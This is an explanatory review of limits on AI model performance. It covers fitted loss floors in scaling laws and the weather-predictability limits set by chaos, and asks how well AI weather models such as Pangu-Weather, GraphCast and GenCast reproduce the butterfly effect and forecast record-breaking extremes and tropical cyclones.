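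*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) ran a cleaner test by simulating error curves whose true floor was zero. The standard formula still produced floors that made up between 1% and 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. In 117 published curves the median share was 96%, which a curve with no floor could also produce. The 2020 study had a similar result when its models solved mathematics problems. The question fully determines the answer, so the entropy is zero, but the fitted floors for the harder test problems were 0.28 and 0.14.

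Leaving the floor out isn't a solution. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits the losses of five image compressors without a floor, so its formula predicts that the loss will eventually approach zero. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that omitting the floor cuts the fitted exponent almost in half for a family of six language models.

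The published floors for language that nearly agree all come from smooth curves fitted to one set of experiments, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives 1.817 nats per token for the training runs behind Chinchilla, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives 1.785 or 1.762 for nearly the same data, depending on the formula. For small models that saw only 50 tokens of context, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives an estimate of 3.18 from a different collection of text. According to the same paper, the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because no known process assigns a true probability to every text. Some physical data has an advantage here, because an engineer can measure a thermometer's noise in a laboratory and calculate its floor without training any model.

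Uncertainty about the floor also affects practical forecasts. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared two designs for models that take in both images and text. One relies on a separately trained vision network, and the other learns directly from pixels. The pixel design was less efficient at every scale they tested, but the gap was narrowing, and they estimated that it would close at about $6.1\times10^{21}$ operations. They had six measurements for each design, covering a tenfold range of computing power, and assumed that both designs had the same floor. Moving that floor by up to 10% in either direction gives estimates from $4.8\times10^{21}$ to $9.0\times10^{21}$ operations.

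### Does a floor on the loss put a ceiling on ability?

A model whose loss is close to its floor may still have useful things to learn from its data, because the loss counts useful and useless bits equally. The floor does limit performance on the exact task that the loss measures. No model can forecast step 40 of the logistic map from a 20-digit measurement, however large it is and however long it trains.

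The fitted floor on the loss for 32 × 32 images was 6,806 nats per image. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, so identifying the right one takes at most $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is about a thousandth of that floor. A model could therefore be within about 0.1% of the floor and still be unable to tell a dog from a lorry.

Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict the pixels of 32 × 32 web images and trained them further to classify ImageNet pictures of the same size. Above about 10 million parameters, the pixel loss had nearly flattened out, but classification errors kept falling as the models got larger. Networks without pretraining stopped improving at much smaller sizes. The researchers concluded that a great deal of meaning lies in the "last few bits" above the floor. The experiment is old and used tiny pictures, and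 since fitted floors are unreliable, the models may have been further from the true floor than they seemed. Either way, the flattening of the pixel loss was a poor guide to how much larger models could still improve at classification.

The jet models show a similar pattern. Between the smallest and largest of the last five models that Uslu and colleagues trained, the loss fell by only 3.5%. Across 141 pretrained models, a lower loss was associated with better results after further training on two standard tasks, recognising jets from top quarks and telling quark jets from gluon jets. Both tasks closely resemble the pretraining, and Uslu and colleagues warn that the loss alone may not predict performance on new physics questions. A model can also have a low average loss and still fail on rare sources, as Li and Teng's analysis showed.

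Many tasks also don't require a long forecast. The logistic map stays at 0.75 if it starts there exactly, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. Any small deviation roughly doubles at each step, so a state measured as 0.75 to 20 binary digits soon moves away from 0.75. But a controller that measures the state and adjusts it slightly at every step can hold it near 0.75 indefinitely without predicting more than one step ahead.

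## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

For the logistic map, a more precise measurement always gives a longer forecast, but this may not be true of the atmosphere. In the 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather can be predicted only a limited time ahead, however small the error in the starting state. If he was right, chaos sets a fixed limit on how far ahead any weather model can forecast, whatever data it learned from.

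### Lorenz's argument

Air moves on many scales, from gusts to pressure systems thousands of kilometres across. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that an observer could not distinguish some fluids with many scales of motion from random systems, even though the fluids obey deterministic equations. Errors double faster in smaller eddies and spread from them to larger ones.

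Let $\tau$ be the time that errors take to spread from eddies half the size of the largest weather systems to those systems themselves. In the kind of turbulence that Lorenz emphasised, the wind difference across an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size $L$, so the eddy turns over in a time proportional to $L^{2/3}$. Halving the size therefore multiplies the time by $r=2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63. An error that starts in a vanishingly small eddy reaches the largest scale after

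$$T=\tau(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{\tau}{1-r}\approx2.7\,\tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 4 days and the largest systems are 5,000 km across. Knowing everything larger than about 5 km (ten halvings) perfectly would allow a forecast of 10.7 days. Knowing every smaller eddy perfectly as well would add only two and a half hours. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that Lorenz's better-known 1963 equations, with the butterfly-shaped attractor, have no such limit because they don't describe how different scales interact.

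According to Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's argument is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy pattern that doesn't suit them. In the real atmosphere, wind energy follows that pattern only below about 400 km. On larger scales, eddies of different sizes turn over at similar rates, so the time errors take to spread from one scale to the next no longer shrinks with size, although only a few doublings in size separate 400 km from the largest systems. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, added that nobody had proved whether the full equations of fluid motion have a finite prediction horizon. They found evidence for one in simulations and real forecasts, but only in some weather situations.

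*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the customary two-week limit to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. The limit did not come from Lorenz's theory. Lorenz (1975) warned that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but does not determine how fast.

### Tiny errors in AI models

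An AI model that had learned how the atmosphere behaves at every scale should show the same burst of error growth. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found no such burst in Huawei's Pangu-Weather. Tiny changes to the starting state grew so slowly in this model that better measurements would extend its forecasts without limit.

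Selz and Craig widened the test to six AI models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They started each model from five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by a thousandth of the real uncertainty about that day's atmosphere. For comparison, they also ran ICON, a German physics-based model. On a 2.5 km grid, the squared wind differences between ICON's five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly in areas of rain.

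None of the AI models reproduced this. The differences grew slowly from the start in Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's much larger Aurora. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some fast growth, but it came from numerical noise and had no connection with rain. This growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when Selz and Craig ran the models on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips.

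Selz and Craig also tested directly for a limit on forecast length. They varied the starting error from today's level down to a thousandth of it, and measured forecast length as the time the squared wind differences took to reach a quarter of their eventual size. In ICON, smaller errors gave steadily longer forecasts at first, but the gains shrank below about a tenth of today's error, and forecast length levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, forecast length kept increasing across the whole range tested, with no reduction in the gains.

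ICON is also a model, and nobody can rerun the real weather from a slightly different start to see which behaviour is right. For everyday forecasts the difference hardly matters, because the errors in today's starting conditions are so large that they immediately grow at the slower rate, which all the models reproduce. Selz and Craig suggest there may be exceptions, such as outbreaks of heavy thunderstorms over continents.

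Those experiments mostly used models that give one forecast for each starting state. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, 2026) tested four models designed to produce a range of forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and a version of NeuralGCM. They ran 50 forecasts with each model from the same June date. At large scales the forecasts diverged at realistic rates, and the main differences moved towards larger scales over time, as they should.

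Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth on small scales, but their evidence is limited. At scales of about 400 km, the forecasts from each of GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS already differed about as much as they could at the first step, so the differences could not grow rapidly. Only NeuralGCM's forecasts started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow. Its coarse grid, or a filter that removes fine detail, could explain that.

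### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by training an AI weather model to predict backwards in time. This is possible because AI weather models learn from pairs of atmospheric states, and either state can serve as the input. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on 40 years of ERA5, one to predict the state 24 hours later and the other to predict the state 24 hours earlier. Each network reached more distant dates by repeating its 24-hour step.

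Both networks were scored by anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and actual patterns of departures from normal for the time of year. A perfect match scores 1, and forecasters usually treat 0.6 as the limit of useful skill. The test variable was the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up, which shows the large high- and low-pressure systems. The forward network's score stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backward network's for 6.5 days.

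It is surprising that the backward network worked at all. Friction and mixing wipe out differences, so many different pasts lead to nearly the same present. Running the equations in reverse turns tiny errors into enormous ones. In a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple a tenth as long as another fades 100 times as fast. In reverse it grows faster by the same factor, so the finest errors dominate almost at once. Even in Lorenz's three-variable equations, errors grow 16 times as fast backwards as forwards.

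ERA5 includes regular corrections from observations, which might have helped the network that predicts backward in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the test on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model without such corrections. Networks trained on this output could also predict the past, though they again predicted the future better. On both datasets, tiny changes to the starting state grew slowly in both directions.

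### What happens when the data include the fast scales

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the forecast skill, the missing butterfly effect and the successful backcasts to coarse-graining, which means describing a system with fewer, larger-scale or slower variables than it really has. ERA5's grid is too coarse to capture small-scale motion, its data omit some variables, and a 24-hour time step skips anything that appears and disappears within a day.

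They tested this on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that links eight slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, to 256 fast ones, which represent small-scale motion. They generated the data themselves, so they could choose exactly what to leave out. They trained 12 networks of the same design, all on squared error. Six learned from the slow variables alone and six from all 264. The time between input and output was 1, 5 or 10 steps of the program that solves the equations, and each group had a forward and a backward network for each of these times.

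The networks trained on the coarsest data, with only the slow variables and 10 solver steps at a time, behaved like the weather models. They forecast well, could predict the past and lacked the butterfly effect. In the networks trained on all the variables and single steps, small errors grew explosively and predictions of the past diverged, as they should according to physics. These networks also forecast the slow variables less accurately, with errors about seven times as large.

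The growth rates of tiny errors, measured in the slow variables, show how much the missing variables matter.

| System | Error growth rate (per time unit, about 5 days) |
|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 |
| Network trained on all variables, 1 solver step | 26.8 |
| Network trained on slow variables, 1 solver step | 3.05 |
| Network trained on slow variables, 10 solver steps | 2.81 |

A network that never sees the fast variables can still learn their average effect on the slow ones, but it has no fast variables in which errors could multiply. By contrast, finer grids tend to improve physics-based models, because the models then rely less on approximate formulas for small-scale processes. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe of ECMWF wrote in *Living with the butterfly effect* (2015) that errors spread faster in less faithful models. Among the Lorenz 96 networks, however, the most faithful had the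 fastest-growing errors.

Part of the sevenfold loss of accuracy may simply come from a larger starting error. The network that handled all 264 variables made nearly as large an error in one solver step as the coarsest network made in ten, so it had more error to amplify. The measured growth rates are stronger evidence because they show how fast two nearby states separate within the same network.

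For a test on real weather, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They ran each version continuously, although the model's developers meant the shorter steps only to fill gaps between the longer ones. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour step but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Tiny errors also grew much faster, and the growth spread from small scales to large ones.

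This fits the coarse-graining account but doesn't prove it. The 1-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day, and each step adds error. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains and behaved unphysically near the poles, and its errors did not consistently grow fastest where it was raining. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step made little difference as long as the fast variables were missing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour model's behaviour is the real butterfly effect.

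### Does training towards the average explain it instead?

A rival explanation starts from the pull towards the average, which blurs forecasts. *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, by Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, analyses this effect. Beucler and colleagues note that absolute error, which Pangu-Weather's developers used instead of squared error, pulls forecasts towards the median.

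The same pull toward the average could explain the missing butterfly effect. The errors in ERA5's atmospheric states are about a thousand times as large as the changes Selz and Craig tested. Two starting states that differ by so little could represent almost the same set of true atmospheres, so their average outcomes are almost the same. A perfectly trained model should therefore give almost identical forecasts for both.

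The score used in training affects how blurred a forecast is. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) trained GraphCast further with a modified score, which improved the finest detail it could represent realistically from 1,250 km to 160 km. But sharpness alone doesn't restore the butterfly effect. GenCast learns to generate individual possible futures instead of their average, and its maps are much sharper, but it lacks the effect. The Lorenz 96 networks were all trained on squared error, yet the effect appeared in those with the most complete data.

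The two accounts are compatible. If the data determine the next state exactly, only one future is possible, and the average is that future. Coarse-graining hides information, so several futures become possible, and training on squared error favors their average. The Lorenz 96 result therefore shows that training on squared error isn't enough to remove the butterfly effect, but averaging may still contribute when information is missing. The effect also disappears with PlaSim data, which contain no measurement errors, so errors in ERA5 can't be the only reason.

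### Skill beyond 30 days, with hindsight

In a study first posted in 2025, Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead a model could predict the weather from the best possible starting state. They used a version of GraphCast with a 1° grid (about 110 km at the equator). Starting from ERA5, they ran a forecast, compared it with what happened next and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. They then adjusted those numbers slightly and repeated the process. They began with two days of weather and extended the period three days at a time.

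Adjusting the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state to fit the following 14 days of weather cut the forecast's squared error at day ten by 86% on average across 732 starting times in 2020, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of those starting times, the adjustments were fitted to 32 days of weather using more precise arithmetic, and the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days. The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state.

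Nobody can use this method to forecast, because it needs the coming month's weather as an input. The logistic map shows how hindsight helps. Suppose someone measures the first 20 binary digits of the map's starting value and then watches the next 40 steps. They can work out the missing digits from those steps, add them to the starting value and "forecast" all 40 steps. A suitable starting value exists, but no one could have known it in advance, and the map is as chaotic as before.

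Little in the adjustments carries over to other dates, either. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1 to 2%. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, although Pangu-Weather could accept only part of the adjusted data.

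Vonich and Hakim argue that because the adjusted forecasts followed real weather for a month, large-scale weather may be predictable for at least that long, and small-scale errors may affect it only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some support. In simulations of two winter storms, the largest starting errors were at the largest scales, so these errors may often limit forecasts more than tiny ones do. But GraphCast lacks the rapid growth of small errors that is thought to limit how far ahead the weather can be predicted. A GraphCast forecast that follows the real weather after being fitted to it therefore doesn't show that the real atmosphere would have taken the same path from a slightly different start.

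### What the ceiling depends on

How far ahead the weather can be predicted depends heavily on the size of the weather pattern. In physics-based simulations, a tiny disturbance completely rearranges the clouds within 6 to 12 hours but takes about two weeks to rearrange the largest weather patterns. The limit also varies by region and variable. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations with a limit of 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. In their own experiments, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface stayed predictable for longer than any other variable.

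The same forecasts can count as skillful for days longer under a different score. The correlation between Vonich and Hakim's forecasts and the real weather stayed above the usual 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, but it was still statistically significant at 33 days. According to another study they cite, averaging many forecasts extends skill to about 23 days, because the average leaves out the details on which the forecasts disagree.

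Chaos therefore sets different limits on how far ahead large and small weather features can be predicted. Leaving out fast, small-scale motion seems to help AI models forecast the large highs and lows, which the usual scores measure, but it doesn't help predict which valley a thunderstorm will hit.

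## Forecasting weather beyond the historical record

Chaos would limit forecasts even for a model with a perfect record of past weather. Most AI weather models are also limited by their training data, which covers only about 40 years of ERA5. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the training record contains no example. A physics-based model solves the same equations whether or not a temperature has occurred before, whereas an AI model has to extend patterns it learned from milder weather. AI models may do worse than physics-based ones on unprecedented extremes, a risk that Beucler and colleagues call a "fundamental limitation". Several studies from 2026 dispute the evidence for this risk.

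### Training without strong cyclones

Gray swans are too rare to provide many test cases. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created test cases by deleting storms from the training data. They used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They judged a storm's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

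They prepared five training sets:

- the full data
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data
- the data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept, to check whether having less data mattered
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

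The researchers trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, which roughly corresponds to Category 5.

One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee, which strengthened rapidly in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training data included strong cyclones showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and they kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks trained without strong cyclones weakened it. They still predicted storm tracks and ordinary global weather about as well as the other networks, so the usual scores would not have revealed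 the problem.

The reduced training set still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without any from the western Pacific or North Atlantic still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, their forecasts were about as good as those of networks trained on the full data set.

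Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted winds balanced the pressure differences around each storm, as they should above the lowest layer of air. The winds were out of balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had been trained on strong cyclones. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain why only some of the networks failed, and correcting it might not fix the ones that did.

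The random-removal control makes this strong evidence that FourCastNet needs examples of intense tropical cyclones. But the networks had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, a much larger jump than most new weather records make over the old ones. FourCastNet is also an old model that gives a single forecast for each starting state. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they tested only FourCastNet.

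### Dubai's record rain

Dubai's extreme rainfall of April 2024 was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). The models may have been able to forecast this local record because they had learned from similar events elsewhere, which Sun, Hassanzadeh and the other researchers who studied the case call translocation. One storm is limited evidence, but it is consistent with what happened when strong cyclones from only one ocean were removed from FourCastNet's training data.

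### A test on hundreds of thousands of records

The most systematic case against AI models comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for thousands of the heat records.

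Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three AI models that each give a single forecast, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range, especially in the first five days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The researchers concluded that AI forecasts have an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

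*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for the size of the errors, from a repeat of the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. Zhang's team had scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which ECMWF starts its daily forecasts. Scored that way, the typical error on heat records two days ahead was 0.9 degrees for HRES and 1.4 to 1.5 degrees for the AI models. On cold records it was 1.3 degrees for HRES and 1.9 to 2.3 for the AI models, and on wind records it was 1.2 metres per second for HRES and 1.5 to 1.6 for the AI models.

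### Why a correct average falls short on record days

Part of this pattern would appear even if the AI models had no cap. Suppose that on many summer days a forecaster correctly knows that tomorrow's temperature has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The local record is 40°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38, and over all these days its errors average out to zero. If we keep only the days when the temperature $Y$ exceeded some threshold $u$, the average shortfall is

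$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Y>u]-\mu=\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)},\qquad a=\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is 38, $\sigma$ is 2, $\varphi(a)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $a$, and $\Phi(a)$ is the share of the curve below $a$.

| Days included | Share of days | Average temperature (°C) | Forecast too low by (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 38.0 | 0 |
| Above 40°C, the record | 15.9% | 41.1 | 3.1 |
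| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7 | 4.7 |
| Above 44°C | 0.1% | 44.6 | 6.6 |

Judged only on record days, the forecast would seem stuck at 38 and miss by more as the margin grew. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that this also happens with other distributions. Selecting days by their outcome also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 41 every day would be almost exactly right on average on record days but 3 degrees too warm overall. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

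GraphCast and similar models learned to forecast close to the average, so their growing shortfall doesn't prove that their forecasts are capped. But selection alone doesn't explain why HRES did better. Wessel and colleagues found that for more than 80% of heat records in 2022, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts representing the range of likely outcomes. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, not smoothed by averaging. But single temperatures picked at random from the forecaster's bell curve would also average 38 on the record days. HRES must therefore have had better information about those days, a general tendency to forecast higher values, or an easier dataset to match.

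Zhang's team knew about the dilemma and ran a second test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. In a similar test by Van Velthoven and colleagues, which model did better on heat depended on whether they measured errors against ERA5 or the operational analysis.

A forecast that is too mild can still be a useful warning. If temperatures of 40°C often follow a forecast of 37°C, an experienced user who sees 37°C can prepare for 40°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) turned each forecast into a range of probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts from the same model. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and forecast range tested. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather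 Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that AI models and HRES contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how well their predicted values match what happens.

These results show potential accuracy, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to the same year of records they used for the comparison. In a separate test with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted it to earlier years, and the loss of accuracy generally grew as the thresholds became more extreme.

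### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

Forecasting probabilities avoids reducing a range of outcomes to one number. Weather services do this by running an ensemble of forecasts. If 8 of 50 exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 16%.

Researchers compare such forecasts with proper scores, which are best on average when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. One is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of a record is 16%, a forecast of 16% scores 0.134 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of zero scores 0.16. The score has to include days without records, because if we counted only the days when a record was broken, the best forecast would always be 100%.

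To judge how far a temperature might go beyond the record, researchers add up Brier scores for every threshold above the record $r$:

$$\int_r^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $z$ or lower, $y$ is the actual temperature, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This score is a threshold-weighted version of a standard measure, the continuous ranked probability score. It penalises missed records and false alarms, but not errors below the record.

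Wessel and colleagues used such scores to compare two of Google's AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 36 hours earlier and all those made 12 hours earlier.

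The miss rate has the same weakness as Zhang's test, because it counts only days when a record was broken. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's miss rate to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted too many records. About 72 records occurred for every 100 predicted, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected ensemble. The correction improved the Brier score by only 14%, so wider ranges don't fully explain the AI models' advantage.

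Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts further beyond the record, using forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022 from four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast. They measured how far conditions went beyond the old record in standard deviations of the yearly extremes at that place. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better two standard deviations beyond it. The advantage mostly persisted for cold records too.

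The AI models' advantage in forecasting wind shrank as winds went further beyond the record, especially at longer lead times. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. The small GenCast was worse on wind at every margin beyond the record.

Most of the AI models' gain on the deepest heat records two days ahead came from avoiding false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted more than eight times as many of these records as ERA5 contained. Only 28 occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and on those the full range of WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast exceptional heat when it occurs. The evidence is better for cold, where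 WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted error on the deepest records that occurred was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

### Which record of the weather counts as true?

ERA5 and the operational analysis often differ on whether a record was broken, partly because the operational analysis for 2022 used newer code than ERA5 and a 9 km grid instead of a 31 km one. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for that year in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

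The disagreement is large enough to reverse a ranking. The table gives the typical errors that Van Velthoven and colleagues calculated for forecasts two days ahead in 2020. The forecasts and the selected records are the same throughout, and only the dataset used to measure the errors changes.

| Model | Heat, ERA5 (°C) | Heat, operational (°C) | Cold, ERA5 (°C) | Cold, operational (°C) | Wind, ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, operational (m/s) |
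|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For temperature, HRES is the worst of the four models when judged against ERA5 and the best when judged against the operational analysis. Zhang's team judged each model against its own reference in their main test, so that test doesn't settle which model forecasts temperature records best. When they used the operational analysis as the only reference, HRES performed best, consistent with the table.

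HRES keeps its lead on wind whichever dataset is used. This is the best-supported part of Zhang's result, but it covers only cases chosen because a record was broken, which favours a model that forecasts records often. HRES predicted 4,438 wind records two days ahead and GraphCast predicted 1,210, while ERA5 contains 2,676. When both models predicted a wind record, GraphCast's errors against ERA5 were smaller.

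AI ensembles also tend to score best against the dataset they learned from. Google trained WeatherNext 2 further on the operational analysis, and much of its advantage on heat records disappeared when it was scored against ERA5 instead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

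Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was still 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 19% better three and a half days ahead. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based one, perhaps partly because a grid cell averages over hills, valleys and towns. The stations are the best check available, but they aren't fully independent, because ECMWF uses their readings in both analyses.

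### Better cyclone tracks, weak peak winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because their worst winds cover a small area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on 178 cyclones. It scores predicted tracks by the probability each ensemble assigned to the area around the storm's actual position.

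FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, had better track scores than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that every system had predicted well enough to compare. The operational GenCast outscored the ensemble for 78% of those storms. In tests on storms from 2021 to 2023, with models trained only on ERA5, GenCast outscored it for 68% and FourCastNet 3 for 58%.

FGN and GenCast also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately, but they underestimated peak winds for roughly the first week of a forecast. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. The AI models' peak winds may be too low because cyclone winds in ERA5 are too weak. Further training on the operational analysis didn't remove the error, and the predicted storms stayed closer in strength to those in ERA5.

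Although the AI forecasts made storms' winds too weak and their pressures too high, stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as consistently as in the operational analysis. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if stronger winds always came with lower pressure, was −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the analysis.

Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are not rare. This is probably why FourCastNet still predicted tracks well after Sun's team removed the strong storms from its training data. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so their comparison doesn't show how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

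### Deleted storms and real records

Removing storms from the training data shows what a model needs to have seen to forecast them. Researchers control which storms are missing worldwide and can compare the resulting model with an otherwise identical network. The method shows little about how often missing storms would matter in practice, since real training data contains plenty of Category 5 cyclones.

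Tests on real record-breaking weather show how well current systems work, but they rarely involve weather that is new to the model. When London first exceeded 40°C in 2022, such temperatures were already ordinary in Seville. AI models also usually scale each variable by its global average and spread, so a value that is extreme for one place need not be an unusual input. New records also rarely exceed old ones by much. Of the 5,129 heat records in Van Velthoven and colleagues' main test, only four exceeded the previous extreme by more than 2.5 standard deviations.

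AI ensembles can therefore be better than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting the local heat records that are broken every year and still be unable to forecast a cyclone stronger than any in their training data. Retraining a modern ensemble model on data without strong storms would test this directly, and Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind.

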